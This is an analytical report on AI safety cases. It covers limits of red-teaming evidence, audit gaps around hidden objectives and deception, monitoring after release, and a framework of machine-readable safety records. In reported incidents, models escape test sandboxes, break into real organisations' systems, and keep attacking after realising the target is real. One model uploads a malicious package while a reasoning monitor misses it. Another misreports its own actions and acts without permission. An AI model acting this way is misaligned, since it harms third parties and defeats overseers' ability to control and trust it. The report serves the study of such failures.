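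Other inputs come from outside red-teaming. Experts have to judge how long misusers will persist, and the developer needs further evidence that the assistant adds no comparable risk in other ways. The example covers only novices with less than $30,000 who pursue one route to harm. Clymer and colleagues describe a method rather than results from a real product, so their paper does not show that a developer could estimate these inputs accurately. But it states its assumptions, so critics can see which ones to challenge.

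### What other safety cases leave out

Many published safety cases for AI do not give a reader enough information to check them in this way. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, searched the literature up to August 2025. From more than 3,000 search results, they selected 112 studies of safety cases and structured safety arguments. Many of the safety cases in these studies relied on red-teaming, stress tests or audits but did not specify one or more of five things:

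- whether the pieces of evidence were independent;
- how much of the system's use they covered;
- how recent they were;
- whether someone else could reproduce them;
- which claims they supported.

Without these details, a reader cannot tell how much the results add to one another or whether they still apply to the current system.

Lee and colleagues say that "many" of the 112 studies had these gaps but do not report how many. They do report that no more than 10% of the studies linked their claims to monitoring of the system in use. They also found that safety cases often claimed a system was "no worse" than another without establishing that the other system was safe.

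The sample consists of published research, including several older works that are not about AI, so it may not represent the safety cases that developers write privately. Lee and colleagues also propose a template that would require the missing information, which gave them a reason to look for these gaps. Still, the outside review of DeepMind's case found similar gaps. For instance, DeepMind had attached test results directly to claims without a separate argument for why the results supported them.

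### The audit gap

A safety case with complete records can still make a claim that its tests cannot support, because red-teaming and similar tests record only what a model does. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that laws and official guidelines increasingly expect developers to make such claims, for example that a model has no hidden objectives or that it shows no early signs of escaping human control.

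Their main argument is that a model that hides an objective throughout a test leaves the same record as a model that has no such objective. The record then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a thousand more tests like it would add no evidence. This applies fully only to a model that never reveals its objective. A model that revealed it in one test out of 100 would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 500 independent tests unnoticed (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%). A clean record over that many tests would therefore be good evidence that the model is not hiding an objective it occasionally reveals, though it could still be hiding one it never reveals.

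Seth and Sankarapu distinguish claims that behavioural tests can support from claims that also need evidence about the model's internal workings.

| Claim | Behavioural tests | Evidence from inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's bias or robustness is within stated limits | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a certain capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
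| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

The second row covers the presence of a capability, whereas DeepMind claimed the absence of one, which is much harder to show by testing.

The "audit gap" is the difference between the access that a rule's accepted evidence assumes and the access that independent evaluators can get. Seth and Sankarapu rank access on five levels. At the lowest, evaluators send messages and read the replies. At the next three levels, they also see documentation, then some of the model's internal activity, then all of its internals and training data. The highest level is access through the powers of a state. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and found none for which evaluators had enough access for every claim.

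That count depends heavily on interpretation, and Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts. California's SB-53, for example, requires developers to report how they assess catastrophic risks. Seth and Sankarapu infer that such a report must show the absence of hidden objectives, and they rate the law's gap as severe. But the law accepts the developer's own tests and documents as evidence, and these do not require deep access. The gap appears only if one accepts their inference. Their point about what behavioural tests can show does not depend on it.

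One remedy is to look inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study of linear probes, simple programs that detect patterns in a model's internal activity. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But running them requires access that outside evaluators rarely have, and Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone. They propose a voluntary trial, and if it fails, they want governments to narrow the claims that developers have to support. Singapore's AI Verify programme, which received the best rating of the 21, already comes close to this because it mostly asks for measurable properties, such as robustness to specified inputs.

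### Stopping a release takes less evidence

Scattered results can be good enough for some decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had found problems in internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. The model had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

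To justify releasing a model, a developer has to argue that every serious risk is acceptably low. One good reason to think otherwise is enough to stop the release, so OpenAI did not need to combine these findings into one measure of risk. In safety-case terms, each finding was a rebutting defeater, meaning evidence against the claim that the model was fit for release.

This is a real defence of current practice, but it covers only the decision to stop a release. If GPT-6.1 Astra had matched its predecessor in both areas, OpenAI would still have had to consider everything those tests did not measure, including problems nobody had thought to look for.

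The cancellation is also weak evidence that safety findings can override a company's commercial interests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as part of the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users. An assistant that misreports its own actions is a poor product as well as an unsafe one, so OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to cancel it.

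OpenAI hopes to continue training from the same base model, so it will have to work out which of its findings apply to the next version. Results that were enough to stop one release may do little to justify another.

### Do safety cases help?

If safety cases are hard to get right, developers might do better without them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses two objections from AI safety researchers. Greenblatt argues that safety cases harm people's judgement about what is true (bad "epistemic effects") and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues want developers to test models both with and without safeguards. They object that with a safety case, a developer needs only one compelling argument and can then stop testing.

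Feakins and colleagues reply that the second objection misreads established practice, in which engineers keep assessing a system until they retire it. They take the first more seriously because safety engineers have a similar worry about "paper safety," where a safety case merely approves a decision already made. Someone writing a safety case starts with a conclusion to defend, which makes it easy to collect favourable results and explain away the rest.

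The DeepMind review is some evidence that writing out the argument helps. The reviewers noticed many of the problems on their first reading, including that the case was incomplete, because DeepMind had stated its premises and outsiders could challenge them. A list of test scores would not have included the premise that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. But no second team reviewed the same scores without the argument for comparison. The review also does not show that its criticisms changed any decision at DeepMind, so it can't establish that safety cases make AI systems safer.

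Another difficulty is that reviews take a long time. A three-month review would use up most of the four months for which DeepMind expected its argument to hold, and this review came out almost a year after the safety case. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, a month after its predecessor. The reviewers suggest that close contact with the developer could save effort, because a team could reject an incomplete case early and ask for what was missing. They leave open whether a review could be quick enough for commercial release schedules.

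Supporters of safety cases for AI often point to their use in aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues accept this reasoning only if AI developers adopt the methods those industries use. Without those methods, AI safety cases share little more than a name with the ones used in aviation and nuclear power, and a good record there is no reason to trust them.

### Justifying a release after the fact

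Feakins and colleagues argue that most safety cases for frontier AI start too late. The developer trains a model, tests it and then argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing unacceptable. Aerospace engineers also rely on tests, such as firing birds at engines, but they support their claim that an aircraft is safe with decisions throughout the design process that made an accident less likely.

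An AI developer could do something similar by identifying hazards before training and recording what it did about each one. It might remove material from the training data to limit what the model learns about dangerous weapons, or reject a design that would make the model's reasoning harder for people to read. The safety case would then include both decisions and the tests of whether they worked.

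Feakins and colleagues acknowledge some exceptions, such as Buhl and colleagues' brief discussion of evidence from a system's whole life. But other researchers propose separate safety cases for individual stages, such as pre-training, and Feakins and colleagues object that this separates decisions that affect one another.

The comparison with aircraft has limits. Engineers design an engine to a specification and can usually explain why a design choice makes it safer. Lee and colleagues point out that AI developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, so a safety case has to depend partly on how the finished model behaves. Records can show that a developer filtered its training data, but only tests can show whether the model still learned what the developer tried to remove.

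That is a reason to use both kinds of evidence. In their third counter-case, the reviewers of DeepMind's case similarly argue that model tests alone cannot justify a high-stakes release. They also wanted evidence that DeepMind controlled changes between versions, that someone had independently checked the testing software, and that someone had the authority to stop a release. A model that deliberately did badly on DeepMind's tests would have undermined all 16 results, but it could not have changed a decision the company had made and recorded before training began.

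## What does a safety case need to stay valid after release?

Most of a safety case rests on facts that can change after release, although some do not, such as a decision the developer recorded before training. Lee and colleagues point out that a company building on someone else's model cannot keep the system it assessed unchanged, because the supplier may update the model without notice. An expiry date, such as the four months DeepMind gave its argument, does not help if a change comes before that date.

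### Six steps from a claim to a decision

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a management system for revising safety cases over time, and Lee and colleagues build on it by linking claims to live measurements. The procedure breaks down into six steps.

1. The owner links each claim to its evidence and to an indicator, a quantity that the owner can keep measuring in use and that should move if the claim stops being true.
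2. The owner sets a limit for each indicator before release.
3. A person or a program detects a change. Either an indicator crosses its limit, or an event occurs that the owner had listed in advance, such as a new model version.
4. The owner traces which claims depend on whatever changed.
5. Testers repeat the tests behind those claims, or design new ones if the old ones don't cover the change.
6. Someone with the authority to stop the system decides whether use may continue, with or without restrictions.

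The list of events has to include some that happen outside the system. Bengio and colleagues call for continual testing of safeguards partly because attackers keep changing their methods, so a safeguard can become less effective even if its code doesn't change.

The first two steps might produce the following for the online shop's assistant, which has 10,000 conversations a week (the numbers are invented).

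| Claim | Weekly indicator | Limit | Events that require a retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant refunds no more than €200 per order | Orders that receive more than one refund | 6 | A new model; a change to the refund tool |
| Hostile messages rarely produce harmful answers | Harmful answers in 500 conversations that staff read | 2 | A new or compressed model; new instructions; a newly published jailbreak |
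| The assistant describes the shop's policies correctly | Complaints about wrong information | 5 | A new type of document in the store |

Each limit is a compromise between missed faults and false alarms. Suppose that two orders a week normally receive a second refund for a good reason, such as a parcel with two broken items. If these cases are independent, six or more will occur by chance in 1.7% of weeks, so a limit of six would cause about one false alarm a year. If a fault tripled the average to six, the alarm would have only a 55% chance of going off in the first week. A limit of five would raise that to 71% but cause almost three false alarms a year.

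### One alert at the shop

One week, nine orders receive more than one refund. This would happen by chance in only about one week in 4,000, so the shop's engineers look for a cause. The change log shows that the supplier replaced the model nine days ago and that the shop began adding customers' reviews to the document store a month ago.

A new model may use the refund tool differently, and a review may contain hidden instructions, so both could affect the claim about refunds. The engineers read the nine conversations. In seven of them, the assistant split one large refund into several payments of €200 or less, and none of the seven involved a review. The engineers then rerun their 300 scripted requests for more than €200. The tool rejects them all, as it did before release, because the script never includes two refunds on the same order. When the engineers write a test that includes two,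 the tool fails it.

The manager switches off the refund tool and sends refund requests to human staff, while the assistant keeps answering questions. The engineers add a per-order limit, run both tests and turn the tool back on. The safety case now contains a new test and a corrected argument.

The shop could do all this only because it had a written claim, a change log and access to the full conversations. It would have had trouble at every step with only the four scattered results it started with.

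| Step | What stands in the way |
|---|---|
| Link claims and evidence | The developer's 3% and the vendor's 95% support no written claim, so nobody knows which indicator would show that they are out of date |
| Set a limit | The developer counted attacks, and the shop's logs count conversations with customers |
| Detect a change | The supplier may not announce a new model, and the filter's vendor keeps its own logs |
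| Find the affected claims | A result that does not name the model version cannot be matched to the change |
| Retest | The developer keeps the 1,000 attacks and the judge |
| Decide | Each supplier can judge its own component, but none of them sees the whole assistant |

Public notices from suppliers could help with detection. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, OpenAI has given itself six business days to disclose unexpected behaviour by its models when a case is ready to publish, and 12 when it needs a minor investigation. Larger cases can take longer, particularly those involving other companies. The shop could list such a notice as a trigger for retesting, but it would still have to work out whether it uses the affected model.

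According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has also committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report sooner if further training changes the model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments. These update requirements apply to OpenAI's own reports, so a product builder would need a separate agreement to be told about each revision.

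### A revision at OpenAI

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI went through much of this procedure. OpenAI had given some employees access to a model trained to work on a task for a long time. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured, so OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of the internal environments in which the model had gone wrong, then restored limited access.

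The replay was a sensible retest, but an easy one, because OpenAI built the monitor after seeing those failures. It supports the claim that the monitor catches known kinds of faults. OpenAI found the original faults through limited use and would probably have to find the next unfamiliar one the same way.

### A fault in the test environment

OpenAI's tests had missed something. A safety case is harder to repair when the tests ran under the wrong conditions, because several companies may have tested many models in the same faulty environment.

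This happened in 2026 with tests built by Irregular, a company that evaluates how well AI models can attack computer systems. In these tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left them with it. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six, across three incidents, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

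Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified the three incidents by the next. The search was fast partly because the company generally stores full transcripts of such tests. But nobody had noticed the intrusions when they happened, not even the two victims Anthropic had contacted by the time it published its findings.

The count of three was too low. Anthropic later explained that the AI agents it had used to find the relevant transcripts had missed a set from environments that also had internet access. Staff found the missing set in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, so the fault had gone unnoticed for about six months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses,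 and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

These searches were for harm, but a safety case also depends on the runs in which nothing harmful happened. A model with an unexpected internet connection might find a hint online and score too high, or spend hours on unrelated real websites and score too low. Either way, the score no longer measures what it is used to measure in the safety case. To repair the case, its owner needs a list of every run that used the faulty setup. Anthropic did not state in its July account how many of the 141,006 runs had an open connection or whether any published score had changed.

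### Records that would identify every affected result

Anthropic had to search for symptoms of the faulty configuration. If each run had included an accurate record of its setup, the company could have looked up every run with that configuration instead of depending on how well an AI agent searched.

A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, proposes that evaluators keep a dated "receipt" for each run. It would include:

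- the version of the test environment and its software;
- the network access that was actually in effect;
- the list of intended targets;
- the model and the safeguards that were switched on;
- whether the run shared its environment with other customers' tests;
- an identifier for the stored transcript and other evidence.

The second item is the most important here. Anthropic believed its runs had no network access, so recording that belief for every run would have been useless. Somebody has to test the connection and store the result with the run. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company has since August asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the network configuration before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model that cannot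 reach its intended target may look for another. And they should phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), because an instruction still applies if the environment is misconfigured.

The fifth item matters because Irregular had other affected customers besides Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed a similar fault in a test Irregular had built, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* counts three AI developers with breaches linked to Irregular. According to SC Media, Irregular said its customers' disclosures all traced back to one underlying issue in one evaluation scenario. If so, good results from the three developers would not have been independent of one another.

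Even this explanation leaves an outsider unsure which results to discard. Anthropic states that its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario. Irregular may have used "scenario" more broadly, perhaps to mean a common template, but the two statements share no identifier, such as a version number for the environment, that would settle the question.

SC Media proposes adding two more duties to evaluators' contracts. An evaluator would have to notify every customer whose tests ran in a faulty environment, even if it discovered the fault during someone else's test. It would also have to tell customers, on request, which of their past runs were affected. Large AI developers can often get this information informally because they work closely with their evaluators, but a small company that bought one test probably cannot.

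### OpenAI's safety cases for training

A change can also invalidate an assumption that many claims depend on. Developers had assumed that a model in an isolated test environment would stay there. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of such an environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After that, isolation was no longer enough to argue that a model was harmless during testing. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone.

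In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that the argument can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

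The documentation would cover how training discourages harmful behaviour, how well the environment contains the model and how reliably monitors detect problems. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that developers should check whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which this recognition would block progress. They should also store transcripts in a form nobody can alter. Anthropic could then have run its searches even if a model or an employee had tried to hide what happened.

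Several of the proposed rules deal with revising the safety case. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, a second person would look for gaps in the case, estimate the risk separately, and write a "dissent report" to which the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. If someone later found a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, the company would immediately activate a plan to pause every affected run.

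杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, describes another rule, under which developers should be able to easily identify every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, so that they can undo the effects of its outputs. For instance, if such a model had written training examples or graded another model's answers, the fault could outlast the model. With a list of its uses, developers would know which later results to recheck.

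The dissent report responds to the worry that people who write a safety case collect only favourable evidence. How well it works will depend on who writes it. An employee whose colleagues want the run to continue has less freedom than an outsider, though the author has to convince only one senior leader, since each has a veto. The guidelines also make the leaders in charge of a run answerable for its safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them a reason to take the case seriously and perhaps also a reason not to reopen it.

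### Reviews between research, internal use and release

The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a three-stage process for the whole path to release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same announcement, gives details of the second stage.

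| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly needs to show |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxed environments, with no live internet during frontier training | The containment withstands attacks by OpenAI's strongest models, and monitors detect attempts to escape |
| Internal use | More of the internet, employees' messages, code and internal infrastructure | The model behaves as intended, and monitors and other controls prevent it from bypassing restrictions or leaking data |
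| Release | The accounts, files and tools of outside users | The model's behaviour and the controls around it are together sufficient for this wider access |

When a model moves from research to internal use, it is no longer contained. Even if the containment withstood many attacks, those results are little evidence that the model is safe now that it can read employees' messages. The review between the two stages therefore has to replace the safety case's main argument. The new argument depends more on evidence about how the model behaves, but behavioral results from one setting often don't hold in another.

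OpenAI's monitoring is roughly equivalent to the shop's table of indicators, and there is some evidence of how well it works. On 20 September, a model in training got through a gap in its network restrictions and reached the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. By contrast, the faults in Irregular's environments had gone unnoticed for months. At the time, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

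One quick detection does not establish how many escapes the monitors would miss. Anthropic tested several of its own monitors on its recorded incidents. The new monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the incidents. Another type, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the most worrying one, so an owner who used it as an indicator would have seen no alarm. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 real computers installed it. The model's reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation, and the monitor accepted this.

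Much of the evidence behind OpenAI's reviews is likely to stay private. Under the September guidelines, as 卜 describes them, OpenAI's internal oversight bodies would see the safety cases, and auditors would get enough access to check them. The public would get the findings of investigations into serious incidents and the resulting changes. That is more than a list of test scores, but it would be published after something had gone wrong, so a product builder could not use it to check a claim before relying on a model.

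Outside assessors may publish more. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will have access to resources such as checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's task is especially relevant because a developer can set indicators only for problems it has thought of. The assessors' reports are still to come.

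### Too many alerts

Continuously revising a safety case produces more information than people can read. If the shop had 40 indicators with the same false alarm rate as the one for repeated refunds, it would get about 34 false alarms a year. Staff who investigated each one and found nothing would soon be tempted to stop looking closely.

Anthropic ran into this problem with the environments it uses for reinforcement learning. By spring 2026, it was producing them faster than it could vet them. Automated checks flagged suspect environments, but a person had to decide on each one. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

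AI reviewers can handle the volume of transcripts. A person spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's scan flagged would have needed about 77 working years. But AI reviewers also make mistakes, such as when a monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident.

### Arguments that software cannot update

Software can update an attack success rate in a safety case and flag every claim that cites it. Deciding how the new rate affects the argument is much harder to automate. The argument also sometimes changes even when all the numbers stay the same.

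Anthropic wrote in July that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It was also cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models had stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic later withdrew much of this. Researchers reran the models from selected points in the same transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence the models saw. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, it continued its attack, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model kept attacking in most of its reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

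The system had not changed, and no indicator had crossed a limit. People had asked a better question about evidence they already had, and the answer weakened a claim about the models themselves. A program that linked claims to live measurements would not have detected this. Automatic responses, such as the rollback in Zhao's framework, work better when someone has already worked out what a given signal means.

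The stored transcripts made the correction possible. Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour, including an exercise with no permitted solution. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures, partly because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

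### Retesting and delay

Retesting takes time, and it has recently caused long interruptions for developers. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence of Astra's ability to attack computer systems as reasons to strengthen its safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. The new security requirements caused significant costs and delays to research, and monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the escape on 20 September.

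Similarly, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month in the spring, flagged more than 10% of those in use, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. After the July incidents, it also paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models.

A pause of that kind also stops the tests that produce safety evidence. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved projects to secured environments, which should have shortened the gap in testing. Outside testing is also limited by release schedules. If an independent evaluation takes at least 20 business days and a supplier releases a new version every month, the result will be out of date almost as soon as the evaluation is finished.

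Developers can save work by repeating only the tests that a change affects, but they need good records to identify them. A company that cannot tell which results came from a faulty environment has to choose between stopping everything and trusting results that may be wrong. When the cause is still unknown, stopping everything is safer. The shop only had to switch off its refund tool because its engineers could trace the alert to one claim, so customers could still ask when their parcels would arrive.

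## Can machine-readable records join the evidence together?

The shop's engineers traced their alert by reading a change log and nine conversations. Zhao proposes that software do most of this work. In the Composable Assurance Framework, every test result becomes a record that a program can read, and a set of rules determines what happens to the records when developers change or combine what they tested. Zhao designed the framework to run inside a pipeline, the chain of automated steps that builds, tests and releases each new version of a system.

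### Six fields for each result

Zhao calls a record about an artefact A a Formal Safety Assertion and gives it six fields:

FSA(A) = (P_id, D, M, v, E, C).

The table explains the fields using Zhao's image classifier example and an invented record of the red-teaming result the shop got from its supplier.

| Field | Zhao's example | The supplier's result (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| P_id, an identifier for the property | Robustness.Adv.L2 | Jailbreak.Resistance |
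| D, a description for people | Robustness against slightly altered images | Refusal of harmful requests under attack |
| M, the metric | Accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks | Share of 1,000 attacks that failed |
| v, the value | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| E, the evidence | The model's hash and a link to the test log | The model's hash and a link to the test log |
| C, the context | Model design, image set and software version | System prompt, judge, filter switched off |

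The hash ties the record to one exact version of the model. If the supplier retrained the model, its hash would change and the old record would no longer match. The shop would not have to guess which version the 3% attack success rate belongs to.

The rest depends on how carefully testers fill in the fields. Zhao doesn't specify what the context must include, so a record that omitted the judge would still be in the correct format. There is also no separate field for the number of attempts, which makes it harder for a program to work out how precise the value is.

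### Three rules and a graph

The first rule, propagation, applies when a developer transforms one artefact into another. For a transformation T, it turns the old record F into a new one:

F′ = f_prop(F, T).

The new record may describe a different kind of property. In one of Zhao's examples, a dataset has a record listing it as free of personal information. Once a developer trains a model on the data, the risk is that the model has memorised parts of it. The new record therefore holds a score between 0 and 1 for how well the model resists attacks that try to discover which examples were in the training data.

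The rule identifies the next test but cannot calculate its result from the old record, so somebody has to run those attacks to get the score. Fine-tuning raises the same problem. The two versions of Llama 3 had identical scores before fine-tuning and very different ones afterwards, so a sound rule could only mark the old score as out of date.

The second rule, aggregation, combines records from several artefacts that a developer joins together:

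F′ = f_agg({F₁, F₂, …, Fₙ}, T).

Zhao's example is an ensemble, in which several models vote on each answer. If one model has a robustness of 0.8 and another 0.6, a "conservative" rule would give the ensemble the lower value, 0.6. If the votes were weighted, developers could use a different function, such as a weighted average.

The third rule, dependency, makes one record conditional on others. Zhao defines a chatbot as "truthful" only if its documents have passed an accuracy check and its search component reliably finds the right passages. The company's release policy can then require a truthful system without listing both conditions, and if the company later adds a third condition, it only has to change the definition.

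Under the formula for this rule, a claim of truthfulness is valid only if both conditions hold. Zhao's sample policy reverses this and treats the claim as valid once the software has verified the conditions. But the conditions are necessary for truthfulness, not sufficient. A language model can retrieve an accurate page about a 30-day returns period and still tell the customer 60 days.

The records and the links between them form a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links with no loops. Zhao treats this graph as the living safety case. Before each release, a program follows the links, compares the recorded values with the company's policy, and allows or blocks the release. Zhao estimates that checking hundreds or a few thousand records would take seconds.

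When an artefact changes, the program can often avoid a full check. It marks the artefact as "dirty", follows the links to everything that depends on it, and recalculates only those records, reusing the stored results for the rest. For example, if the shop's staff corrected a page about deliveries, the program would recheck the document store and any claim about accurate answers, but not the refund tool.

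This works only if somebody has put the right links in the graph. When the shop added customers' reviews to its document store, it gave attackers a new route to the model. If the graph had no link from the documents to the model's resistance to attack, the program would reuse the old red-teaming result and report that nothing relevant had changed.

### Zhao's chatbot

Zhao illustrates the framework with a chatbot that, like the shop's assistant, looks up documents before it answers. The story begins with 8,000 documents that have an accuracy of 0.95. The company adds 2,000 from a less reliable source, with an accuracy of 0.80. The propagation rule takes an average weighted by the number of documents:

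(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000)/10,000 = 0.92.

The program stores this value in a new record, along with the hashes of the two records it came from.

Next, the company trains the component that searches the documents. A program reads the training log to check whether the model's error on data held back from training stayed below 0.05 for the last ten passes through the training data. It did, so the program creates a record that training finished properly. A dependency rule invalidates any later score for the search component if this record is missing, so the company cannot rely on a good score from a broken training run.

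After release, a monitoring service checks a sample of the chatbot's answers. The factual error rate starts at 2% and several weeks later reaches 5% in a sample of 1,000. The company's policy requires an alert when the rate reaches 3% and a rollback when it exceeds 4%. The program therefore sends the engineer on duty an alert with a link to the new record and restores the chatbot's previous version.

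### Checking the arithmetic

Zhao does not test the rules against real outcomes. The calculations in this part are this report's own. They show that each rule depends on a fact missing from the records.

The value of 0.92 is the probability that a document chosen at random is accurate. Customers don't choose at random. If the 2,000 new documents cover a product that has just gone on sale, they might supply the answers to 60% of queries, and the accuracy in use would be

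0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.86.

Based on the record, the update would pass a policy that required 0.90, even though the documents customers relied on fell below that threshold. The rule needs the share of queries that draw on each source, which the company could estimate from its logs.

The ensemble's robustness depends on how the models vote and on whether they fail on the same inputs. The table shows what can happen when one model is right on 80% of inputs and the other on 60%.

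| How the ensemble decides | Lowest possible robustness | If failures are independent | Highest possible robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models must be right | 40% | 48% | 60% |
| One correct model is enough | 80% | 92% | 100% |

If both models must be right, the value is lowest when they never fail on the same input. The first then fails on 20% of inputs and the second on a different 40%, so both are right on 40%. The supposedly conservative value of 60% is therefore the best case. If one correct model is enough, 60% is conservative, and lower than necessary.

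With a third model, the system's accuracy can still fall below the minimum of the models' individual accuracies. Suppose three models are each right on 60% of inputs and the majority decides. All three could be right on the same 40% of inputs, with exactly one of them right on each of the others. The majority would then be right on only 40% of inputs, below the minimum of 60%.

The rollback depends on a sample. With 50 errors in 1,000 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is

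0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000),

or about 3.6% to 6.4%. The whole interval is above the 3% limit, so the alert is well founded. But the interval includes 4%, so the sample does not establish that the rate has passed the limit for a rollback. If the true rate were 3.5%, about one sample in six would exceed that limit by chance.

A cautious company might roll back anyway, since an unnecessary rollback usually does little harm, but it might not help here. Zhao suggests that errors increased because users had started asking about topics that the original documents covered poorly, and the previous version would probably answer those questions no better.

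The program that checks the answers can also be wrong, and the confidence interval doesn't account for this. If the program caught every real error but also flagged 2% of correct answers, a true error rate of 3% would be measured as about 5%.

### Uncertainty and expert judgement

Zhao accepts that the framework works best with measurable and certain evidence, and proposes two extensions. The first would let the value field hold a confidence interval instead of a single number. The company could then order a rollback only when the whole interval was above 4%. With an observed rate of 5%, that would take about 1,825 answers instead of 1,000. The second would let the company choose in advance whether to handle conflicting results by using the worst one, giving more weight to trusted sources or asking a person.

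The second extension is the Expert-Signed Attestation, a digitally signed review for questions that no metric can settle. A release policy might require both a harmlessness score above 0.98 and an ethics reviewer's approval. This would let a company include the judgements that engineers in other industries rely on. Requiring reviews would also bring back some of the delay that Zhao wants to avoid, because a team that releases a new version every day would need a reviewer every day, or a rule for when an old approval still counts.

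Neither extension appears in the chatbot example. The abstract mentions a prototype, but the paper reports no measurements from one, and the chatbot's values are illustrative. Zhao describes in detail how records, rules and automatic decisions could fit together, but the example does not show that the rules give accurate answers or that the system would catch more faults than engineers with a good change log.

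The example also leaves out red-teaming. A sample policy requires a score for resistance to jailbreaks, but Zhao never shows what happens to a red-team result when the model changes, or how to combine one with a result for a filter. Both problems are much harder than averaging the accuracy of two sets of documents, as the example does.

### What a signature can prove

A digital signature, which is optional in Zhao's framework, goes further than a hash by showing who issued the record and that nobody has altered it since. If its suppliers signed their records, the shop could prove which results it had received and when, and a supplier could not replace a bad result unnoticed.

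Neither method shows that the test was valid. Valid records could have contained the false scores from Li and colleagues' faulty software, or Anthropic's mistaken belief that its tests had no internet access.

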